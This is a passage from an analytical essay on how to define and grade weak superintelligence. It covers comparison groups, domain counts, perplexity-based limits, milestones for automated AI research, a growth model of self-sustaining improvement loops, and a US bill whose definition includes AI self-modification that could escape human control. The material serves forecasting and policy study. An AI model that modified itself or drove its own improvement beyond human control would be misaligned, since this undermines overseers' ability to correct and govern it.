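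| Advice on local rules | 30 | 60 | 90 | 95 | 97 |

If a ten-point lead counts as Yudkowsky's "significant margin", then compared with the best unaided individuals, the AI is strongly superhuman in the first four domains and weakly superhuman at translation and diagnosis. It is par-human at drafting and teaching, and subhuman at running a business and advising on local rules.

Under Levels of AGI, the AI counts as Superhuman Narrow AI in each of the six domains where it beats every individual. Its overall level depends on its performance on most tasks. It outscores the typical practitioner in eight of the ten domains, so it is also a Competent AGI. Coverage requires a comparison with groups of experts, so the last column applies. If the standard deviation is 20 points in every domain, the AI passes in proof and protein structure when tested on 400 tasks per domain, but only in protein structure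 when tested on 25.

| Scale | Verdict on the invented system |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Strongly superhuman in four domains and weakly superhuman in two; not a superintelligence |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman Narrow AI in six domains; Competent AGI overall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Specialized generalist, middle stage |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4 if any lead counts; G.3 if the lead must be ten points |
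| Chojecki | Coverage of 0.2 with 400 tasks per domain, or 0.1 with 25 |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not an ASI |

Two people could agree on every score in the table, yet one could truthfully report that this system surpasses humanity in most domains and the other that it does so in a tenth of them. Their counts would differ because they disagree about the minimum lead, the length of the test and, above all, which humans the AI has to beat.

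### Which humans, and with what help

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of AGI definitions. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a psychological profile or on efficiency at learning new skills did not, and under the economic definitions the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

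For the invented system, changing only the comparison group has a large effect.

| Comparison group | Domains with any lead | Domains with a lead of ten points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual, unaided | 6 | 4 |
| Best individual with software | 3 | 3 |
| Team with software | 2 | 1 |

Chess no longer counts as a superhuman domain once the human can use a chess program, because the human can copy its moves. For some years after programs overtook the world champion, a strong player working with a program could even beat the program playing alone. Programs in that period were superhuman only when compared with unaided players.

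"With software" also needs a date, since the tools improve every year. DeepMind's bar for an ASI compares it with tens of thousands of experts who have only the technology of 2010. Chojecki instead lets a tester replace the human experts with the best existing automated system. This is useful for tracking progress, but it no longer tests whether a machine is superhuman. A new chess program that tied with Stockfish would have no margin, even though it could beat any human player.

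The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the grade. An employer deciding whether to replace a specialist wants to know how the AI compares with one person using the usual software. A government worried about AI that could outdo its laboratories and security agencies needs a comparison with teams. A grade can be useful to either of them if it names its comparison group. Grading against two groups is better, because the gap between the results shows how much people gain by cooperating.

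Good human scores are scarce, however. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to Levels of AGI, says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or include robust comparisons with human performance. Teams are the most expensive group to test, since a tester would have to pay many specialists to work together for weeks. Many claims of superhuman ability therefore probably rest on comparisons with whichever individuals the testers could afford to pay.

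### Where one domain ends and another begins

The number of domains depends on who draws up the list. The invented system leads the best individuals by ten points in four domains out of ten, or 40%. If a mathematician splits proof into algebra, analysis, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and the system is equally strong in all five, it leads in 8 domains out of 14, or 57%. That majority moves it from G.3 to G.4, although its abilities haven't changed. If a business school instead splits running a business into five subjects, the system leads in 4 domains out of 14, or 29%.

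Merging domains can make a system look superhuman in a field where specialists still beat it. Suppose an AI scores 70 at contract drafting and 83 at diagnosis, for an average of 76.5. The best lawyer scores 85 at drafting, and the best doctor scores 80 at diagnosis. The lawyer scores only 30 at diagnosis, but the resulting average of 57.5 is still the highest of any person. In a merged domain called "professional advice", the AI beats every individual by at least 19 points, though a client who needs a contract drafted should still hire the lawyer. Comparing the AI with a team avoids this problem, because a team can include both the lawyer and the doctor.

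Fixing the list of domains before the test stops anyone from redrawing it to suit the result, though it doesn't make the list correct. Chojecki requires his tasks and scoring to be fixed in advance in the same way. A tester can also report the count under two or three reasonable lists, and give a range if the verdict changes. Scores for particular domains are more robust than any total, because splitting business studies into several domains can change the total but not how well a system proves theorems.

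### The objection that abilities do not line up

Some philosophers would say that no list of domains can make the overall grade reliable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that for any way of combining all abilities into one score, another that is about as plausible gives a very different answer. For example, with equal weights, the AI in the invented profile averages 73.3 and the best individuals in each domain average 75.2, so the humans win. If proof and programming count double, the AI wins by 76.1 to 74.5.

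Some researchers call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike the human pattern. Even within one domain, a system can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. An AI that averages 92 at mathematical proof might prove theorems that nobody else can and also make errors that a first-year student would catch. A margin based on averages hides this, so a grade should also include how often the AI does worse than an ordinary practitioner. That figure may be more useful than the average to someone deciding whether to check the AI's work.

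Chilson and Schwitzgebel would abandon the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They think an AI with some superhuman abilities and some deficits is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. If they are right, "weakly superintelligent" could describe a lasting condition rather than a brief phase on the way to full superintelligence.

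Their prediction is weaker than their point about scores. A different architecture is likely to produce an uneven profile of abilities, but that profile could still be above the human level in every domain. A system that was slightly better than the best people at its worst task and a thousand times better at its best would be very strange and superhuman at everything.

The objection to a single score is sound, but grading by margin and by number of domains does not require one. One system clearly ranks above another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in some. If each system is better at something, a careful grader lists the differences without ranking the systems. Any count of domains is partly a convention, but this does not affect the claim that a system beats the best mathematicians by a stated margin.

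### Adaptability instead of a list of skills

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects to breadth as a goal and denies that even humans are general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and that an ordinary computer can beat him easily. In their view, people are good at a small set of tasks that evolution made important and cannot perceive most of what lies outside that set. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that the brain is extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

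Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed goal for AI: a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Progress is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which avoids the need to test every skill on an ever-growing list.

A count of the domains in which a system is superhuman doesn't measure how quickly it can master new ones. Suppose that one system is superhuman in six domains and would need a year to master a seventh, while another is superhuman in none but can master any domain in a week. Seven weeks later the second system could lead by seven domains to six, and a forecaster who had looked only at the count would not have predicted this. But speed of adaptation can't replace the count, because a tester still has to choose which domains to teach and what margin is enough. Goldfeder and colleagues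 leave open what makes a task useful, so the list of domains remains unfinished.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to beat generalists, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They don't expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins as well as a specialist. The theorem only weakly supports this expectation because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about often share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity.

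If specialists do win, graders must decide what counts as one system. A simple program could send chess positions to Stockfish and protein sequences to AlphaFold. It would be superhuman in two unrelated domains, but nobody would consider the combination a new kind of intelligence. The floor that Zhang and colleagues set for specialized generalists excludes this program because it would be useless at almost everything else.

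### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

OpenAI has recently promoted a measure that does not use domains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both measures are better.

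Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can track general progress even when no one knows which abilities will appear. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He also wants the measure to apply regardless of how much of the development process AI has automated. This resembles a grade of ability in the working sense, which also separates a system's level from how its makers reached it.

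*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal treats superintelligence as a matter of degree, since a series of limits makes sense only if AI can be more or less superintelligent.

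Davidmanheim objects that the number depends on how a company splits text into tokens, and that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first averages 0.80 per token, short of Pachocki's range, and the second averages 0.625, past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if everyone used the same text.

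Other reactions were fairly positive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a commentator from METR, an AI evaluation group, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing AI than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

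As Mowshowitz notes, the proposed measure applies to the base model, which is the model before the later stages of its training. In one of those stages, reinforcement learning, the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model better at mathematics or programming without changing the measured value. Counting characters instead of tokens would not fix this deeper problem.

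This makes perplexity unsuitable as a grade of superintelligence. Two models with the same perplexity could have quite different ability profiles after further training, and the number involves no comparison with humans. Perplexity is better suited to early warning, because a laboratory can calculate it before knowing what a new model can do, whereas grading domain by domain requires someone to think of the right tests first.

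### A graded definition

The pieces that hold up can be combined. On this definition, a system is weakly superintelligent, relative to a named group of humans with stated tools and time, if:

- in at least two domains that draw on different abilities, it leads that group by a stated minimum margin even after the tester subtracts two standard errors, or else performs optimally where nobody can do better;
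- it does not do so in virtually all domains on a list that the testers fixed in advance;
- it does at least as well as an unskilled person at most other cognitive tasks;
- no self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI is under way.

The requirement for different abilities comes from G.3 and excludes AlphaZero, whose three games are closely related. The minimum standard on other tasks excludes calculators, AlphaFold and the program that only connects Stockfish to AlphaFold. Both cut-offs are conventions, so someone could reasonably require five domains instead of two, as long as they said so.

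With a minimum margin of ten points and 400 tasks per domain, the invented system qualifies against the best unaided individuals based on its leads in proof, programming, protein structure and chess. It also qualifies against individuals with software, based on proof and protein structure. Its ten-point lead over them in programming is too small once the tester subtracts two standard errors. Against teams with software, it has a large enough lead only in protein structure, so it doesn't qualify. These results assume that no self-sustaining loop of self-improvement is under way, which test scores can't establish. A system 16 points ahead of the best unaided programmer, for example, might already be doing much of the work on its own successor.

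## Drawing the line at AI research

Counting domains gives AI research the same weight as chess or translation. Many forecasters would give it far more, because a system good enough at AI research could build other systems that were good at everything else. On this view, the number of domains in which the first system was already superhuman would matter very little.

This is Good's argument again. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named its missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows without limit. If the gain halves each time because the work gets harder (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off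 only about 21% above its starting point. A machine that can do AI research might therefore change a great deal or very little, depending on how fast the work gets harder.

The "seed AI" in Bostrom's 2009 essay is a system built to do this work on itself. Yudkowsky had defined the term in 2007 as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". This defines a seed AI by its purpose, so it could start with few other abilities. But Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement only after the system had gained considerable general intelligence, so he did not picture a narrow system starting the process.

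Today's language models are not seed AIs. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that current models have no special insight into how they work. OpenAI plans a large workforce of AI systems that would do what human researchers do now. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this "easy" recursive self-improvement, and reserves "hard" for an AI that changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. When an AI trains a new model the easy way, the new model's goals could differ from its own. Near-term forecasts are almost entirely about the easy kind.

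Even an AI system that is brilliant at AI research might not produce every other ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. Recursive self-improvement requires only the narrow ones to improve. Suppose that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes a system 10% better at optimising algorithms, but makes it 10% better at running a business the first time, 5% the second and 2.5% the third. Algorithmic progress would get faster and faster, while the system's ability to run a business would almost stop improving.

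Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data about practical work could cause such a gap. They think acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term, with most of the gains in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. They also say it could broaden if a system optimizing only for a benchmark score discovered a way of learning from very few examples, which would help with almost any task. AI research therefore deserves more weight than chess, but a forecaster still needs separate evidence that progress in it will spread.

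### Milestones on the way to automated research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, orders its milestones by what AI can do in AI research, and only later by breadth. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the current five milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later defined the Automated Coder more plainly, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

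| Milestone | Current definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher there |
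| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The Superhuman AI Researcher differs from the Automated Coder in "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company carry out each experiment faster. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, which matters when the company has a limited number of chips to run experiments on.

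The group measures the Superintelligent AI Researcher's lead in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median one, the AI has to be nine above, a level nobody would reach by chance in a population of billions. To qualify as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system would have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

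An AI can meet these definitions while people are still useful. Cunningham's survey includes three relevant terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AI can just about keep a field going by itself. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", the field would go faster without the people. The Automated Coder is close to parity in programming, and the Superhuman AI Researcher is close to parity in AI research, except that the people in the comparison are the world's best. A company at parity may still have good reason to keep its staff. In 2025, the AI Futures Project described a Superhuman AI Researcher as making all human researchers obsolete, which is closer to supremacy.

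Under the group's 2025 test, a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to match the taste, or skill at choosing what to try, of a team in which everyone is as good as the best human researcher. It can outproduce that team by working faster and in many copies, without ever having an idea that the best person could not have had. The Superintelligent AI Researcher is the earliest milestone that requires AI to have better taste than the best people.

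Going from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI means going from one domain to nearly all of them, and the group admits that its method for translating research ability into general ability is very rough. None of the definitions refers to accelerating progress. In some of the group's simulations, superintelligence follows within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher, while in others the process stalls until more computing power is available. A company could therefore have AI that can do all of its research and still not start a self-sustaining loop.

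### What "without recursive self-improvement" could exclude

According to METR (2026), some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. "Without recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. It could exclude any of four things:

- **A tool for researchers.** People decide what to try and use AI for small pieces of the work, such as a few lines of code or the settings of a training run.
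- **Partial automation.** AI does a large part of the research itself, which speeds the work up, while people choose the problems and judge the results.
- **Unaided succession.** AI designs and develops its own successor without human help.
- **A self-sustaining loop.** Progress keeps accelerating even though the number of people and chips stays fixed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from using AI as a tool to partial automation. In 2023 its staff copied code snippets from a chatbot, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Claude can also run whole studies. In one project, AI agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had taken about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could do with correct answers.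 The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI that builds its own successor without human help, and says that AI has not reached this point. Humans still largely choose the problems and judge which results to trust. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" sense and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI labs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, uses the term even more loosely, for any AI system that helps train its successors.

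Unaided succession and a self-sustaining loop can each occur without the other. An AI might build every one of its successors alone, with each taking longer than the last. Progress might also accelerate year after year while people still did a tenth of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become able to do all the research at the same cost as people without any company letting it, because of regulation or slow adoption.

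### Why excluding every loop leaves almost nothing

Forecasters can't avoid these distinctions by excluding all feedback from AI to AI development, as the DeepMind report shows. In it, Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI can improve AI, each with a parallel in human evolution.

The most familiar mechanism is better design, which they compare to genetic evolution. AI can improve the next generation's code, training methods or chips. People could never edit their own genes quickly, so design might matter much more for AI than genetic evolution did for humans.

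Better data corresponds to culture. An AI uses computing power to produce a proof, a program or a long chain of reasoning, and other AIs can reuse the result or the next model can train on it. AlphaZero improved this way. Its design stayed fixed while it played against itself, and the games trained a stronger version that played better games.

The remaining mechanism is a better division of labour. Specialists free up resources, which can support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, however many scientific texts he owned. They doubt that this mechanism has much effect yet, because the "specialists" in today's groups of AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions.

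Genewein and colleagues write that weak loops of this sort are "arguably already at play", in examples such as automated searches for better neural networks, AI-assisted chip design, and AI that helps people write research code. A rule against every loop would therefore disqualify almost any recent language model. It would also disqualify AlphaZero, whose skill at board games posed no risk of runaway progress. Little would qualify except programs written by hand, and perhaps not all of those, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, cites chip design tools as an earlier loop of this kind.

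Excluding only AI systems that build their successors without human help would make the definition too loose. A laboratory with rapidly accelerating progress could keep calling its systems "weakly superintelligent" by leaving a few people in charge of choosing experiments. Forecasters most need to know whether AI progress has begun to drive itself, so the self-sustaining loop is the best thing to exclude, provided there is some way to recognise one.

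### A simple model of the loop

The following is a deliberately simple model, similar to those that economists use for research in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Let R be research effort. Leaving out constants, suppose that

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × R^l

The exponent b describes how quickly research gets harder as software improves. The exponent l describes how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work.

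If the chips and human staff stay fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The effect on research effort depends on the automated share f, which is the weight of AI labour in the research. If research effort R is proportional to A^f, where A is AI labour, then doubling A raises R by about 41% when f is 0.5 and doubles R when f is 1.

Replacing R with A^f gives

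growth rate of A = A^(−b) × A^(fl) = A^(fl − b)

Growth accelerates as A rises only if fl is greater than b. With r defined as l ÷ b, the condition is

f × r > 1

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research effort once and then holds it there. Progress speeds up at first, then slows as the problems get harder. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the time its growth rate is back where it started.

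The table sets b at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers.

| Returns to research (r) | Automated share (f) | f × r | Change in growth rate each time software efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 20% slower |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 10% slower |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13% slower |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1 | No change |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 7% faster |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No change |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 41% faster |

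Unaided succession is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-sustaining loop. If r is 1.2, progress sustains itself once the automated share passes about 0.83, so people could still do nearly a sixth of the work. If r is 0.7, progress would slow even if AI did all the research.

If AI writes 80% of the code, the automated share of research may still be much smaller, since research also needs decisions, experiments and computing time. Cunningham and colleagues give a better way to estimate the weight of each input. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly matches how much that input contributes at the margin. Spending on running AI researchers, compared with salaries and experiments, is therefore a clue to f. Companies publish almost nothing about this split. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power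 used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on this kind of computing is probably still low compared with salaries and experiments.

### Current estimates of r

When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to triple each year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. They stress how uncertain these figures are. Published rates of software progress vary widely, and the table shows the value of r each would imply if research effort triples every year.

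| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Automated share needed for a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early stage of training, small models) | 0.37 | Impossible |
| 2.5 times (early stage of training, largest models) | 0.83 | Impossible |
| 3 times (early stage of training) | 1.00 | Impossible, though full automation would keep growth steady |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.14 | More than 0.88 |
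| 10 times (all stages) | 2.10 | More than 0.48 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. If total effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.58 instead of 1.

Other forecasters' estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts r above 1. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. By December 2025, it had turned to estimating how quickly AI gains research taste. In its new median case, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. That corresponds to an r of about 0.79 under the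 group's conversion formula, though doublings still kept getting faster in 38% of its simulations. In August 2026, one of the group's forecasters raised two estimates of research taste after seeing results from a forthcoming test, which makes a loop somewhat more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole loop, which doesn't require separate values of f and r. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A given proportional gain in software efficiency raises the index by a roughly fixed number of points. From this they calculate that each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to sustain itself.

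The estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Those models were about 16 points above those of early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. In the simple model, f × r is then roughly 0.56, well short of 1. The true figure for that period was probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because experiments don't run faster when staff work faster.

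But 0.56 is an average over more than a year in which AI quickly became more useful to researchers, so the latest models may well be closer to the threshold. Lifland and colleagues report a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, mostly because of AI. That doubling is compatible with f × r below 1, whereas in a loop the pace would keep rising even without new staff or chips.

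### What the simple model leaves out

The model holds hardware fixed, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Progress could therefore accelerate for years without a self-sustaining loop, just because companies were buying chips faster. Anyone who sees acceleration has to estimate how much of it comes from the extra hardware before crediting the rest to AI.

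Better AI earns money that pays for some of those chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop, along with loops between fields, in which progress in one kind of research speeds up another. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors were enough to produce a mathematical singularity within six years.

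The two models can give different results for the same laboratory. In a version of the economic model that Cunningham and colleagues set out, the strengths of the loops add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, and AI's earnings add 0.2 by paying for larger training runs and more data, and 0.15 by paying for more research computing. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates, although the software loop alone would die away. Whether this counts as self-sustaining depends on whether chips bought with AI's earnings are an outside input. "Weakly superintelligent" in the working sense still applies, because progress speeds up only as the hardware grows. A forecaster who cares more about the speed of change than its cause should report both the software loop's strength and the total.

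Experiments take time, too. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips at will. Very fast takeoffs became less likely in the AI Futures Project's model when the project accounted for companies having to train a new system before they benefit from a software improvement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that historical values of r come from a period in which the research workforce grew gradually. A sudden jump to millions of AI researchers might help much less than those values suggest, because they would be working at the same time on problems that people had to solve in sequence.

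The model's most serious omission is tasks that AI can't take over. It assumes that AI labour can make up for a lack of human labour without limit. Suppose instead that a research project needs 80 hours of coding, which AI can speed up, and 20 hours of human judgement, which it can't. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 hours. The first tenfold gain in AI labour made research 3.6 times faster, but the second made it only 35% faster. This means f was about 0.55 over the first gain and 0.13 over the second. With an r of 1.2, f × r fell from 0.66 to 0.15, so the loop weakened as the AI improved.

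Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar within software, which they call a "growth spurt". If two processes each account for half the computing cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then even an infinite improvement will at most halve the total cost. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Conversely, f would jump if AI learned to do the human part of the work.

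Because f and r can both change, a forecaster can use f × r > 1 to describe progress at one time, but not to predict how far it will go. In the simple model, if f × r stays above 1, capability becomes infinite on a definite date, and no real system can reach infinite capability. Ord makes the related point that recursive self-improvement could bring important growth in AI capabilities without explosive progress.

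### Self-modification in law

At least one American bill makes self-improvement part of the definition of superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, says an artificial superintelligence must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals and match or exceed human performance across most domains. It must also have the potential to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly escape human control. AI that someone could easily alter to meet all these conditions would also count.

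The bill requires less capability than Bostrom's definition, since "match" is weaker than "greatly exceed" and "most" is weaker than "virtually all". But its condition about self-modification is more restrictive, so a machine that surpassed everyone at everything but could not change itself would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition and not under the bill. The wording also fits a seed AI better than the automated research that companies are pursuing. If a thousand copies of a model train a new and better one, a lawyer could argue that none of them has modified its own functions.

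A law could instead refer to a self-sustaining loop, but officials would struggle to apply it because only the laboratories know the facts it depends on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* urges governments to get a clear view of how far AI companies have automated their research. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could reasonably publish: how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. An outsider with several years of the growth and spending figures could make a reasonable estimate of both r and f.

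## Whether superhuman ability and self-improvement come apart in practice

The term "weakly superintelligent" is useful to forecasters only if a system can be superhuman in some domains without recursive self-improvement. Specialist programs have met this description for decades. The evidence on general models is newer, and it is harder to interpret because their best domains, mathematics and programming, are also the closest to AI research.

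### Specialists

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After about four hours of training it overtook Stockfish. Self-play was a kind of self-improvement, but the gains shrank as training went on, and they were limited to chess and did not make AlphaZero more useful for AI research.

In a 2020 contest for predicting protein shapes, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. DeepMind had trained it partly on its own confident predictions, another small feedback loop confined to predicting protein structures. AlphaFold has saved biologists a lot of laboratory work, but a protein structure doesn't help anyone train a better language model.

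AI researchers learned from the human-made designs of both systems rather than from the systems' skill at chess or proteins. Superhuman ability and self-improvement would be less clearly separate in a system that specialized in a part of AI research, such as chip layout.

These programs show that a system can be superhuman in some domains without recursively improving itself. Only general models can show whether the same is true of the systems the label is meant for, because the graded definition also requires ordinary competence at most other tasks.

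### What general models did in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of superhuman ability. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with the help of AI. A solution to the invariant subspace problem followed in December. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved way of transforming a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such part. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal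 version passed computer proof checkers.

Every mathematician who had tried to solve either problem had failed, so the human benchmark is about as strong as it could be. But a famous success doesn't show how often AI fails at other open problems. A proof made with AI is evidence of the AI's own ability only to the extent that the AI did the work, and how much it did is clearer for the invariant subspace problem than for the Riemann hypothesis.

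FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Astra's score shows expert ability across more fields than one mathematician is likely to master. But even a perfect score could not show that a model surpasses the people who wrote the problems, because the test needs an answer key and so somebody already knew each answer.

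*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports that the same model got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each, and the model cost under $3 per problem on average. This is mostly expert ability at great speed. But several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, and the errors were in the human solutions, which hints at more than expert ability.

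| Result | Human comparison | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Every mathematician since 1859 | Superhuman ability, for AI and people together |
| Invariant subspace problem | Every mathematician who had tried it, over decades | Superhuman ability |
| 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Specialists who knew the answers to their own problems | Expert ability over an unusually wide range |
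| 49 of 50 on TheoPhysEval | A world expert with about a day per problem | Expert ability, much faster and cheaper |
| 14% of voting answers wrong or outdated | A competent election official | Probably below the human standard |

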